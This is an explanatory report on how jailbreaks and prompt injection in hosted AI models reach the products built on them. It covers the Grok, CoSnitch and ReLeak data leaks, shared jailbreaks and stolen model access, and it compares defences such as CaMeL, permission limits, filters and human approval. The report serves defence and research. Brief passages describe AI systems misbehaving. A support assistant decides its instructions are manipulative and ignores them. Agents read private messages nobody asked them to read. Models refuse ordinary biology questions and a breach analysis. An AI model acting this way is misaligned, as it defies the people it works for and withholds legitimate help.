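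OpenAI started more cautiously with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders later through Daybreak Blue. The general release reviews and repairs code but does not produce proof-of-concept exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

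Anthropic has limited access to a smaller group. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that about 40 organisations were to get access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, when it launched. A developer can watch 40 organisations closely, but a list that short, like the later membership of Project Glasswing, leaves out most of the hospitals, schools and small software firms that attackers also target.

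In June 2026, OpenAI began letting approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products and services for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This gives more defenders some of the benefit of trusted access, but OpenAI then depends partly on the vendors to know who those customers are.

Privacy requirements can also limit which models a customer can use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't keep and for those who reach the models through another company's platform. In both cases, OpenAI is less able to see who is asking and why. A bank that won't let OpenAI store its security data may therefore have to use the more restricted model.

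Defenders also need to be verified before an emergency. During a breach in July 2026, the main cloud model used by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, refused to analyse evidence of the attack. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* says this delayed the company's response. A defender who first applies for access during a break-in may face a similar delay.

To keep thieves out of verified accounts, OpenAI announced that from June 1, 2026, it would require individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to use a phishing-resistant login, which a fake sign-in page can't capture. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had this protection. Verified organisations also have to guard their API keys, because a strong login doesn't protect a key left in a company's code.

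Criminals have already sought access to restricted models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several developers' models. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, but the stolen keys were enough for it to keep attacking other targets.

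## How does a weakness in one model reach the products built on it?

A weakness in a model can affect every product that uses it, but the kind of harm depends on what each product can do and how the model's developer responds. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 isn't known to have harmed any product's users, but Anthropic's withdrawal of the model did harm the products themselves.

A developer that fixes a weakness in a hosted model can protect thousands of products at once, but the fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

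### Four routes of harm

Suppose a travel agency builds an app on a hosted model. The app answers questions, reads web pages, searches the customer's email for bookings and reserves hotels. A weakness in the model could lead to harm in four ways:

| Route | What happens | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack help | Someone jailbreaks the app's model and gets help with a cyberattack | Nobody yet |
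| Attacks on users | A web page contains hidden instructions, and the app sends a customer's emails to a stranger | The customer |
| Attacks on outsiders | Someone uses the attack help to break into a hospital | The hospital and its patients |
| Loss of service | The developer withdraws the model or restricts it | The agency and all its customers |

Using a jailbreak to get help with an attack does not by itself harm the product's other users. The jailbreak changes what the model writes in one conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights or give access to other customers' conversations or emails. Those customers are harmed only if something else happens, such as the developer suspending the agency's account.

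A jailbreak's success rate is a poor measure of how safe a product is for its users. They are more exposed to prompt injection than to jailbreaks, and prompt injection has its own tests and success rates.

### Products that give attack help

Someone who wants help with an attack can choose among many assistants, and the same jailbreak may work on several of them. The CERT Coordination Center collects reports of software flaws and passes them on to the companies concerned. Its April 2025 notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, lists eight companies' assistants as vulnerable to one jailbreak and seven as vulnerable to another. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are on both lists. Each jailbreak worked with almost the same wording on all the assistants it affected, so an attacker didn't need to develop a new one for each.

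Most of these assistants ran on models that different developers had trained separately. Microsoft's Copilot was an exception, since it relied mainly on OpenAI's models. Many products can therefore have the same weakness even if they don't share a model.

The centre considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, though it warned that they could be used to produce phishing emails and malicious software. Its notice doesn't include the number of attempts or how often they succeeded. It also contradicts itself about DeepSeek, listing it among the affected services but marking it as unaffected by the first jailbreak. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was a flaw in the system's architecture. According to the notice, several companies had changed their services to block the jailbreaks. Developers have since replaced those models, so the notice doesn't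 show that either technique still works.

Sometimes the product builder wants to get past the safeguards. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a chatbot whose operators market it to cybercriminals. Paid plans cost $12.99 to $99 a month, or about 5 to 7 cents a message at the advertised limits. The operators denied reselling a jailbroken version of another company's model, but the security company ThreatDown found that they were renting access to existing models.

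ThreatDown had two pieces of evidence that the service used xAI's Grok. Grok's name appeared in the service's code, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok when the researchers asked. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence alone, but here it matched the code. The evidence for Claude was weaker because its name appeared only in the code.

A usage policy that makes product builders responsible for their customers can do little to stop a builder like this, and if the operators are banned, they may just rent a different model. The prices show that the operators expected people to pay for attack help, but not how often the chatbot provided it. The operators' figure of more than 2,300 active users is also unverified.

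### Attacks on a product's own users

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Adversa AI showed that Grok could leak its users' data. The company's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that the leak occurred when a user asked Grok to summarize a malicious web page. The user didn't have to click on anything and saw no warning. The AI Downside's *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026) reports that the attacker received the user's name, rough location, subscription level and current chat history.

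The attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 64%. Even at 20%, if 1,000 people asked Grok to summarise a page containing the attack, it would work against about 200 of them.

The same technique that stole data from another product's users worked as a jailbreak on Gemini, producing content that the model normally refuses to give. Adversa AI's success rate against Gemini fell sharply over the summer, although Google hadn't completely solved the problem.

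Another leak that month involved a flaw called CoSnitch in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that one click on a malicious link could send an attacker whatever the user had shared with Copilot. If the user had connected an email account, calendar or file store, the attacker could get data from those too. The researchers, from the security company Varonis, found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

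Developers were slow to repair some of these leaks:

| Leak | What the victim had to do | Reported to the developer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt, in Copilot Personal | Click a link | August 2025 | Repaired in January 2026 |
| CoSnitch, in Copilot Personal | Click a link | December 2025 | Repaired on August 18, 2026 |
| Grok leak | Ask for a summary of a web page | June 3, 2026 | Still worked on August 19, 2026 |

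Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch, while Anthropic expected to complete many classifier repairs in one to ten days. Microsoft hasn't publicly explained how it fixed the flaw, so it is unclear whether the repair was difficult or the company put other work first.

The United Nations University reports that CoSnitch did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. But researchers found other leaks in that version. One of them, SearchLeak, required the victim to click once and worked despite the extra guardrails that business customers are supposed to have, according to The Next Web. It scored 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the severity scale for software flaws, partly because it required that click.

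Three later flaws, together called ReLeak, didn't require the victim to click anything. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that an attacker only had to send the victim an email. Copilot could leak private work data if it retrieved that email while handling an ordinary request. Microsoft repaired the three flaws between September 17 and November 15, 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

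These cases show what an attacker could do, but they don't measure how many people have lost data. They keep recurring for the same reason, which TechRadar describes as the model's inability to tell instructions from the material it is meant to analyse. This weakness causes a leak only if the product also gives the model access to private data and a way to send it out.

### Attacks on outsiders

When a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the people harmed may never have used an AI product. In the cases Anthropic reported, an attacker with access to a model could steal an organisation's data by exploiting a weakness in its computers, whether or not the organisation was a Claude customer.

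Some attackers steal that access. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models organisations have left exposed. The attackers then use those models to steal passwords and other credentials, and to mine cryptocurrency. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports a Google warning about similar thefts, which can leave a company with a $100,000 bill within minutes.

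It is hard to connect a particular jailbreak to a particular victim. A hospital that investigates a break-in can see which files the attacker copied, but probably not which model wrote the attacker's code. Investigators need logs from the developer or the attacker to find out.

Even with those logs, they would have to estimate how many attacks the jailbreak made possible. Suppose 10,000 people try to get attack help from a product, 1% succeed, and 5% of those who succeed go on to break into an organisation. If four of those five attackers could have done the same with ordinary tools, the jailbreak is responsible for only one break-in. Counting jailbreaks can therefore greatly overstate the harm to outsiders, although even one break-in could be serious if the victim is a large hospital or a power company.

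### Products that lose their model

The suspension of Fable 5 on June 12, 2026 is the best-documented case of a jailbreak report disrupting products. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Eastern time, less than five hours after the government's order.

Cloud customers also lost access to the model. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notice to customers of Bedrock, its service for hosted models. Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions, so buying Fable 5 through Amazon and keeping data in Europe did not protect a company from the suspension.

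GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from Microsoft's other Copilots, also lost access to Fable 5. GitHub suspended the model in all ten places where it had been available, including several code editors, GitHub's website and its phone apps (GitHub, 2026). The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that sessions already running failed and that new requests fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8.

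Suddenly losing an older model that had been part of thousands of products for a year would probably disrupt far more work than losing Fable 5 did. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. GitHub's business customers couldn't use it unless an administrator had switched it on. Anthropic's other models kept working, which gave most products an alternative.

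Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, quotes people who feared this. Nadia Kadhim of the European research organisation Aithos warned that a US government decision could cause hospitals, energy providers and banks to lose necessary services. Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals had been testing the model. Neither described a patient or bank customer who had been harmed.

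A product can also lose part of a model's usefulness even while the model stays online. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Complaints are a poor measure of how often this happened, but every coding product that used Fable 5 got both the repair and its extra false positives.

From the start, Fable 5 came with a condition that Anthropic could keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that its classifiers could detect abuse. The other Claude models in GitHub Copilot had no such condition. A product builder whose contracts forbid anyone else to store customers' data couldn't have used Fable 5 even before the suspension.

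Ordinary faults also spread to the products built on a model. GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) reports that a problem at a model provider made Fable 5 unreliable throughout GitHub Copilot on July 30. GitHub had to wait for the provider to fix it. Product builders need a plan for losing their model, whatever the cause.

### Why a product can be weaker than its model

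A developer tests a model before release, but product builders may change it afterwards. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The travel agency might use 5,000 polite conversations about bookings, none of which contains a harmful request.

Training on bookings alone is like setting *α*, the weight of the refusals in the loss formula for refusal training, to zero. The model could lose its ability to refuse without the loss rising, so training wouldn't correct the mistake. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that this can happen even when the new data is harmless. If the developer hosts the fine-tuned model, the developer's classifiers can still check requests and answers.

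Connected tools make a successful prompt injection more damaging. The same hidden instructions that might make a chat-only app say something false about a hotel could make an app that reads and sends email give away the customer's passport number. In CoSnitch, connecting more accounts to Copilot gave an attacker more to steal. Limits on tools can also fail. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Copilot's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic, but the block failed in the ReLeak attacks.

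A product that reads more outside material is exposed to more attacks. Suppose the travel app has 10,000 customers and reads 50 web pages a day for each of them. If one page in 100,000 contains an injection, the app reads about five malicious pages a day. If 40% of the injections work, as in the Grok test, about two customers a day lose data. An app that never reads the web avoids these injections.

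Products that still run older models can also be more vulnerable. GitHub (2026) announced in July that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 and several other models on September 1, and recommended newer ones. Customers could still choose the old models until then. Product builders have good reasons to delay switching, because a new model may respond differently to instructions they have spent months adjusting. But newer safeguards can be much stronger. In Hall's tests, far fewer known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 than on the older Opus models.

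By that measure, products that fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June moved to a model that was easier to jailbreak. Opus 4.8 was also less capable, so each successful jailbreak was probably less useful to an attacker.

Park and colleagues found that changing the system prompt alone can weaken a model's refusals, so even a builder who changes nothing else has to test the finished product.

### Why a product can be stronger

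A product with a narrow task can be much safer than the model inside it. Suppose a railway uses a model to understand spoken requests for train times. The railway's software accepts only two station names and a date from the model, then looks up the times in a database. If a caller jailbreaks the model into writing malicious code, the software discards the code because it isn't a station name or a date.

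In this example, the software around the model provides the protection. A system prompt that tells the model to discuss only trains is much weaker, because a jailbreak can overcome the prompt as well as the model's refusals. The garden shop's assistant normally talks about roses, but it could still help with an attack if the underlying model is capable of it and the shop passes on whatever the model writes.

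A product builder can also add its own checks, such as a second classifier or a request for the customer's approval before the app sends an email. An attacker then has to get past both the developer's safeguards and the builder's.

### Do different developers' models fail together?

Researchers call reliance on one model an algorithmic monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who studied organisations that use the same system to score people or options. Each organisation may do best by using the most accurate system. But they then make the same mistakes, and society can end up worse off than if they had used separate, less accurate systems.

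Companies can choose models from different developers, but how much this helps depends on whether those models have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time.

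On a second set of questions, which tested 349 models, two models that both answered a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen at random. After the researchers controlled for other differences, models from the same company agreed only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A company that compares only the best models may therefore get less variety than it expects.

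Even unrelated models would sometimes give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They studied 38 models and chose groups of five that constructed their answers in different ways. By majority vote, these groups gave only about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

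Programs written by different models can have the same faults too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent faults would have allowed.

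A standard formula shows how quickly shared mistakes reduce the benefit of having several models:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between forecasting agents that ran on the same model. Ten such agents were worth

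10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

independent forecasters. Ten copies of a model therefore add little more than one.

However, a high correlation between models' errors can overstate how much the models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because the study compared all three models' forecasts with the same outcomes. Three models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

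All these studies measured wrong answers or faulty programs, not jailbreaks. They make it more plausible that the same jailbreak can work on different models, and the CERT Coordination Center's notice shows that some do. Others don't carry over. In tests by Xu and colleagues, an attack that nearly always worked on one model failed completely on two others. Choosing a different developer's model avoids some shared weaknesses, but nobody has measured how many.

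### A thousand products with the same risk

A simple calculation shows why shared weaknesses matter even if they don't make any single product riskier. Suppose there are 1,000 products, and each has a 5% chance of a serious security failure in any year. The expected number of failures is

1,000 × 5% = 50 a year

This is true whether the products fail independently or all depend on one model and fail together. But the individual years look very different:

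| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 50 | 50 |
| A typical year | About 36 to 64 failures | No failures |
| The worst likely year | Slightly more than 64 failures | All 1,000 products fail |
| How often all 1,000 fail | Practically never | One year in 20 |

With a shared flaw, the products have no failures in 19 years out of 20 on average. The chance of ten years in a row without a failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so such a record would be weak evidence that the products are very safe.

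Failures are also harder to cope with when they happen all at once. If 50 of 1,000 travel apps fail at different times, their customers can use the other 950, and security companies can help the victims one after another. If all 1,000 fail on the same day, customers have no working app to switch to, and there are far too few specialists to help everyone.

Real products are between these extremes. Suppose a shared flaw has a 2% chance of hitting all 1,000 products in a given year, and each product also has about a 3.1% chance of failing on its own. Each product's total risk is still about 5%. In most years about 31 products fail, but in one year in 50 all of them do.

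Spreading the products across several models also changes how failures cluster. If five models serve 200 products each, and each model has an independent 5% risk of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The average is still 50 product failures a year, but they usually come in groups of 200. The chance that all five models fail in the same year is about one in three million. That last figure holds only if the models fail independently, which the research on correlated errors gives good reason to doubt.

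### Repairs spread too

A fix can reach products through the same dependence on the model that exposes them to its flaws. When Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, product builders didn't have to install anything. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model active again on Amazon's cloud on July 1, the day it returned to Anthropic's own services. Microsoft also fixed CoSnitch on its servers, so users didn't have to do anything.

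A shared repair helps more the faster it arrives. Suppose a shared flaw appears once in 20 years and exposes 1,000 products until the developer repairs it five days later. Across all the products, that adds up to 5,000 days of exposure, or an average of 250 a year. If each product instead had its own independent flaw once in 20 years, an average of 50 would fail each year. With each builder taking 30 days to make a repair, the total would be 1,500 days a year. The shared model leaves products exposed for much less time overall, but in the year its flaw appears, exposure is far higher, at 5,000 days compared with 1,500.

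The comparison reverses if the shared repair is slow. A repair that took eight months, as CoSnitch's did, would expose the 1,000 products for a combined average of about 12,000 days a year. Product builders that rely on a hosted model therefore depend on how quickly its developer repairs it, as well as on the developer's skill.

Downloaded copies don't receive such repairs automatically. If 200 of the 1,000 products run on copies of an open-weight model and 70% of their builders install the new version within a month, 60 products still have the flaw. Their users remain exposed to any prompt injection the new version would have stopped.

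Installing the new version does less to stop attackers from getting the model's help, because an attacker could keep the old copy and run it privately even if all 200 builders updated their products. Attackers can also pay someone else to remove a model's refusals. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a company that sells access to open-weight models whose safeguards have been permanently removed from their weights.

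Developers of open-weight models therefore have a strong reason to limit dangerous skills before release. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A jailbreak can't unlock a skill the model hasn't learned, and every downloaded copy lacks that skill too.

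Removing the material had a fairly small effect. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous version had scored 33%, so the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement. It may have learned what it kept from ordinary programming, since many of the same skills are useful for hacking.

Moonshot's approach also has drawbacks that a classifier doesn't. Defenders who download the model can't use the removed skills either, and Moonshot can't restore them for verified users as OpenAI does with Daybreak Blue. An attacker with enough data and computing power could try to train the skills back in. Removing cyberattack material also doesn't teach a model to ignore hidden instructions in an email, so a product built on Kimi K3.1 Pro still needs protection against prompt injection.

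## What can product builders do, and who is responsible?

Product builders can't retrain a hosted model, but they decide what it can do inside their product. If a shop's software won't process a refund above $500, nobody can talk the shop's assistant into paying $5,000. Extra filters and human approval are also worth having, but in tests they missed many attacks or got in the way of ordinary work.

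EU law puts most of its current duties on developers, while the main US federal scheme is voluntary. A California lawsuit that could clarify what developers owe the public began only in November 2026.

### An assistant that can pay refunds

Suppose the garden shop lets its assistant read customers' emails and issue refunds. A dishonest customer might write an email that misleads the assistant into paying too much or revealing someone else's address. Another person might jailbreak it to get help with malicious software. The shop could take several measures:

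| Measure | What it would stop | What it wouldn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the assistant to shop business | Most requests for malicious software | A false refund claim, which is shop business |
| A second filter from another supplier | Many emails that try to give the assistant orders | An email that misleads both filters |
| Minimal permissions | Refunds above a limit, and access to other customers' orders | Dishonest claims within the limit |
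| Separating the shop's instructions from the emails | An email that tries to start a new action | A false statement that the shop's rules let the assistant rely on |
| Human approval of large refunds | Refunds that look wrong to staff | Refunds that look right |
| Logging by end user | Repeated fraud, once somebody notices it | The first fraud |
| A tested fallback model | Loss of service when the main model disappears | Any of the attacks |

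### Restricting the assistant to its task

The easiest restriction is a rule in the system prompt, but it is also weak. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested several defences against prompt injection on two small open-weight models. For each defence, the figures below give the success rate of whichever kind of attack worked best:

| Defence | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
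| Rule in the prompt | 91% | 85% |
| Marking text that comes from outside | 84% | 60% |
| Marking the text and adding a detector | 38% | 0% |

The test used a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who studied the detector would probably succeed more than 0% of the time. Leading models may also follow such rules more reliably than the two tested.

A stronger restriction checks the topic before the assistant sees the message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses this for a furniture shop's chatbot. A topic classifier would wrongly refuse only some questions, but it classifies the whole message at once, so it may let through a message that is only partly about furniture. The shop could instead list the requests it accepts and match each message to the list. This is harder to get around, but it turns away honest customers whose requests the shop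 didn't anticipate.

Neither approach would stop fraud that stays on topic. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who asks for a refund on a damaged item. The order record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that adds a $175 repair cost. An assistant that relies on this evidence is still doing its job of handling refunds, but it pays $1,074.99.

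The Amazon researchers built 90 such cases in office work, software projects and online marketplaces. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time across five models.

### A second filter from another supplier

A filter can look for emails that give the assistant orders, but it is less effective against emails that only state something false. In the Amazon tests, a defence that detected and removed suspicious text cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that gave the assistant a goal. Attacks that made a false claim about the current situation, such as the size of an authorised refund, still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

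Adding a filter from another company may not solve this if both companies trained their filters on the same public collections of malicious emails. Suppose 90 out of 100 new attacks resemble those collections, and each filter catches those 90 but misses the other ten. Using both filters would still miss 10% of the attacks, whereas two independent filters that each missed 10% would together miss only 1%.

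*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this effect on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Language models judged whether to block each action, and a separate layer of 174 fixed rules searched each action for suspicious text.

| Pair of filters | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
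| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent filters that would do equally well:

equivalent filters = log(share missed by both) ÷ log(typical share missed by one)

For the two judges, this gives log 0.052 ÷ log 0.105, or about 1.3 filters, so the second judge added roughly a third of a filter. The rules and one judge together were equivalent to about two filters.

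Buying the second judge from a different company brought no clear benefit. One possible reason is that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, as *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out. Another is that some attacks are hard for any filter to recognise. Yang estimated that this difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess shared failures, depending on the method, but couldn't settle on a figure.

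Adding a layer of fixed rules to a language-model filter therefore works better than adding a second language model, provided that the rules suit the product. The rules alone missed 52.9% of the actions in a collection they weren't designed for. The study didn't include actions written to get past both layers, so a determined attacker could succeed more often than these figures suggest.

Every filter also adds false positives. If two filters each wrongly block 2% of honest emails, the shop may lose up to 4% of them. Some filters do far more damage. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks on one leading model from under 10% to zero, but the share of harmless tasks the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

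### Minimal permissions

The shop can limit the damage from an email that gets through by giving the assistant as little power as the job needs. For refunds, the shop's software might:

- accept only an order number from the assistant, and take the amount from the order record
- pay only to the card that the customer used
- pay at most $100 per refund and one refund per customer a month without a person's approval
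- show the assistant only the orders of the customer it is dealing with

With the first rule in place, the invented repair policy has no effect, because the assistant never supplies the amount. The limits also cap losses. If 50 dishonest customers each get the largest automatic refund, the shop loses $5,000 that month, however clever their emails are. But a customer can still claim that a healthy rose bush arrived dead. The order record can't disprove that, and a human employee would face the same problem.

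These limits have to be in the software. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a support assistant that could refund up to $500 and passed an $899 request to a billing administrator. In the same conversation, it decided that other parts of its written instructions were manipulative and ignored them. An assistant might also ignore a written spending limit.

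Permission systems have had very mixed results in tests. Progent, one such system, checks which tools an agent calls and the values it passes to them.

| Study | Effect on attacks | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent on one small model | Success fell from 25.8% to 4.2% | Completed tasks fell from about 45% to 26% |
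| *INFUSE* (2026), an adapted version of Progent | – | Completed tasks fell by 64–75% on three of four models |
| *LivePI* (2026), a two-layer check on tool calls | No attack succeeded | Of 899 ordinary tool calls, the check sent eight for review and blocked one |
| Zhang and colleagues, a policy on tool calls | Success fell only from 17.0% to 15.4% | – |

The Amazon result was poor because the attacks used tools that the task needed. A rule that lets the assistant issue refunds won't stop a refund for the wrong amount unless it also specifies where the amount must come from. General-purpose agents need rules for thousands of tasks, which may explain some of the lost usefulness. The garden shop's assistant has only a handful of tasks, so the shop can write careful rules for each.

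### Keeping the emails away from the planner

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. In the refund example, they would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the shop's instruction to handle a refund request, but not the customer's email. It writes a short program that looks up the order, finds the customer's reason, issues the refund and sends a reply.
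2. A second model reads the email and fills in details such as the order number. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against the shop's policy. It could refuse any refund whose amount came from an email.

In the CaMeL design, an email that tells the assistant to send out the customer list has no effect on the plan, because the planning model never reads it. A company can use this design without access to the model's weights, so *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends it for companies that can't retrain the model they use.

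CaMeL did very well in early tests. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, and agents using it completed about as many tasks as before. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues extended those tests to groups of agents that give each other work. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately.

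They also found that if the agent that reads emails passes an email's text to another agent as part of an instruction, the second agent treats the text as trusted. A version that kept the labels on the data as it moved between agents reduced the rate to 0.0%, but it completed fewer tasks.

Harder tests have shown how much CaMeL can reduce usefulness. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 new prompt injections that stayed close to the user's topic. With no added defence, seven of the 40 succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent small model.

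| Added defence | Successful attacks | User tasks completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 27.5% |
| Small detector | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 40% |
| Language model that removes suspicious text | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 90% |

The difference between one success and three could easily be chance, but the difference between 27.5% and 90% of tasks is far too large to be. On this evidence, a shop that wanted a general email assistant would do better with the language-model filter. CaMeL's disadvantage should be smaller for refunds, where the steps are nearly always the same, because the planner can usually choose the next step without reading an email.

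Results are worse where an agent has to react to what it sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Hidden instructions couldn't add new steps to the agent's plan, but false information on the screen could still make the agent follow the wrong branch of the plan. *INFUSE* found that a control modelled on CaMeL barely changed the attack success rate, though that result applies only to the researchers' own adaptation.

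CaMeL also doesn't protect against jailbreaks. If a customer chats with the assistant directly and the planner treats the customer's request as trusted, the planner will process whatever the customer types, including a jailbreak.

### Asking a person first

Human approval can catch mistakes that software misses, but people approve many actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

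| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests for approval |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model approves some actions and passes on the rest | 53.9% | 10 |
| The person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People who set their own rules did worst, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me" and then usually said yes. People who reviewed every action still allowed 40% of the unrequested ones and blocked about 6% of those the task required.

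The assistant took the unrequested actions on its own initiative, and some seemed helpful. A trained employee might be stricter about refunds, but a fraudster would also work harder to make a refund look normal.

Approval works less well when there are too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents handling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. If the garden shop's assistant issues 400 refunds a day and an employee spends a minute on each, checking them all takes nearly seven hours. If 30 of them are above $100, checking only those takes half an hour.

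Checking refunds one at a time can also fail, because ten refunds of $90 to one household may each look fine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a series of acceptable actions can add up to something the user has forbidden. The approval screen should therefore show the customer's recent refunds as well as the amount in the order record.

### Logs and a fallback model

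Published tests of logging and fallback models are hard to find, so the case for both comes mainly from incidents. If a shop logs which customer, email and model version led to each refund, it can find a fraudulent customer's other refunds and close that one account, though the log won't prevent the first fraud. The log contains personal data, so the shop has to protect it and delete it when it is no longer needed.

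When Fable 5 was suspended, products that could fall back to Opus 4.8 kept working. Before it needs a fallback, the shop should test both models with its real system prompt, using the same attacks and ordinary requests. A fallback from another developer also helps if all of one developer's models become unavailable. If no tested model is available, the assistant can still collect refund requests for staff to handle.

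### Who can repair what

| Party | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's refusals and its own classifiers, for every product that uses the hosted model | A product that gives the model too much power |
| Cloud host | The filters it runs, faults on its servers and access to the model | The model's training |
| Product builder | Permissions, system prompt, its own filters, approval steps and choice of model | A hosted model's weights or the developer's classifiers |
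| Customer | Their own passwords, keys and connected accounts | Anything inside the product, though they can report a problem |

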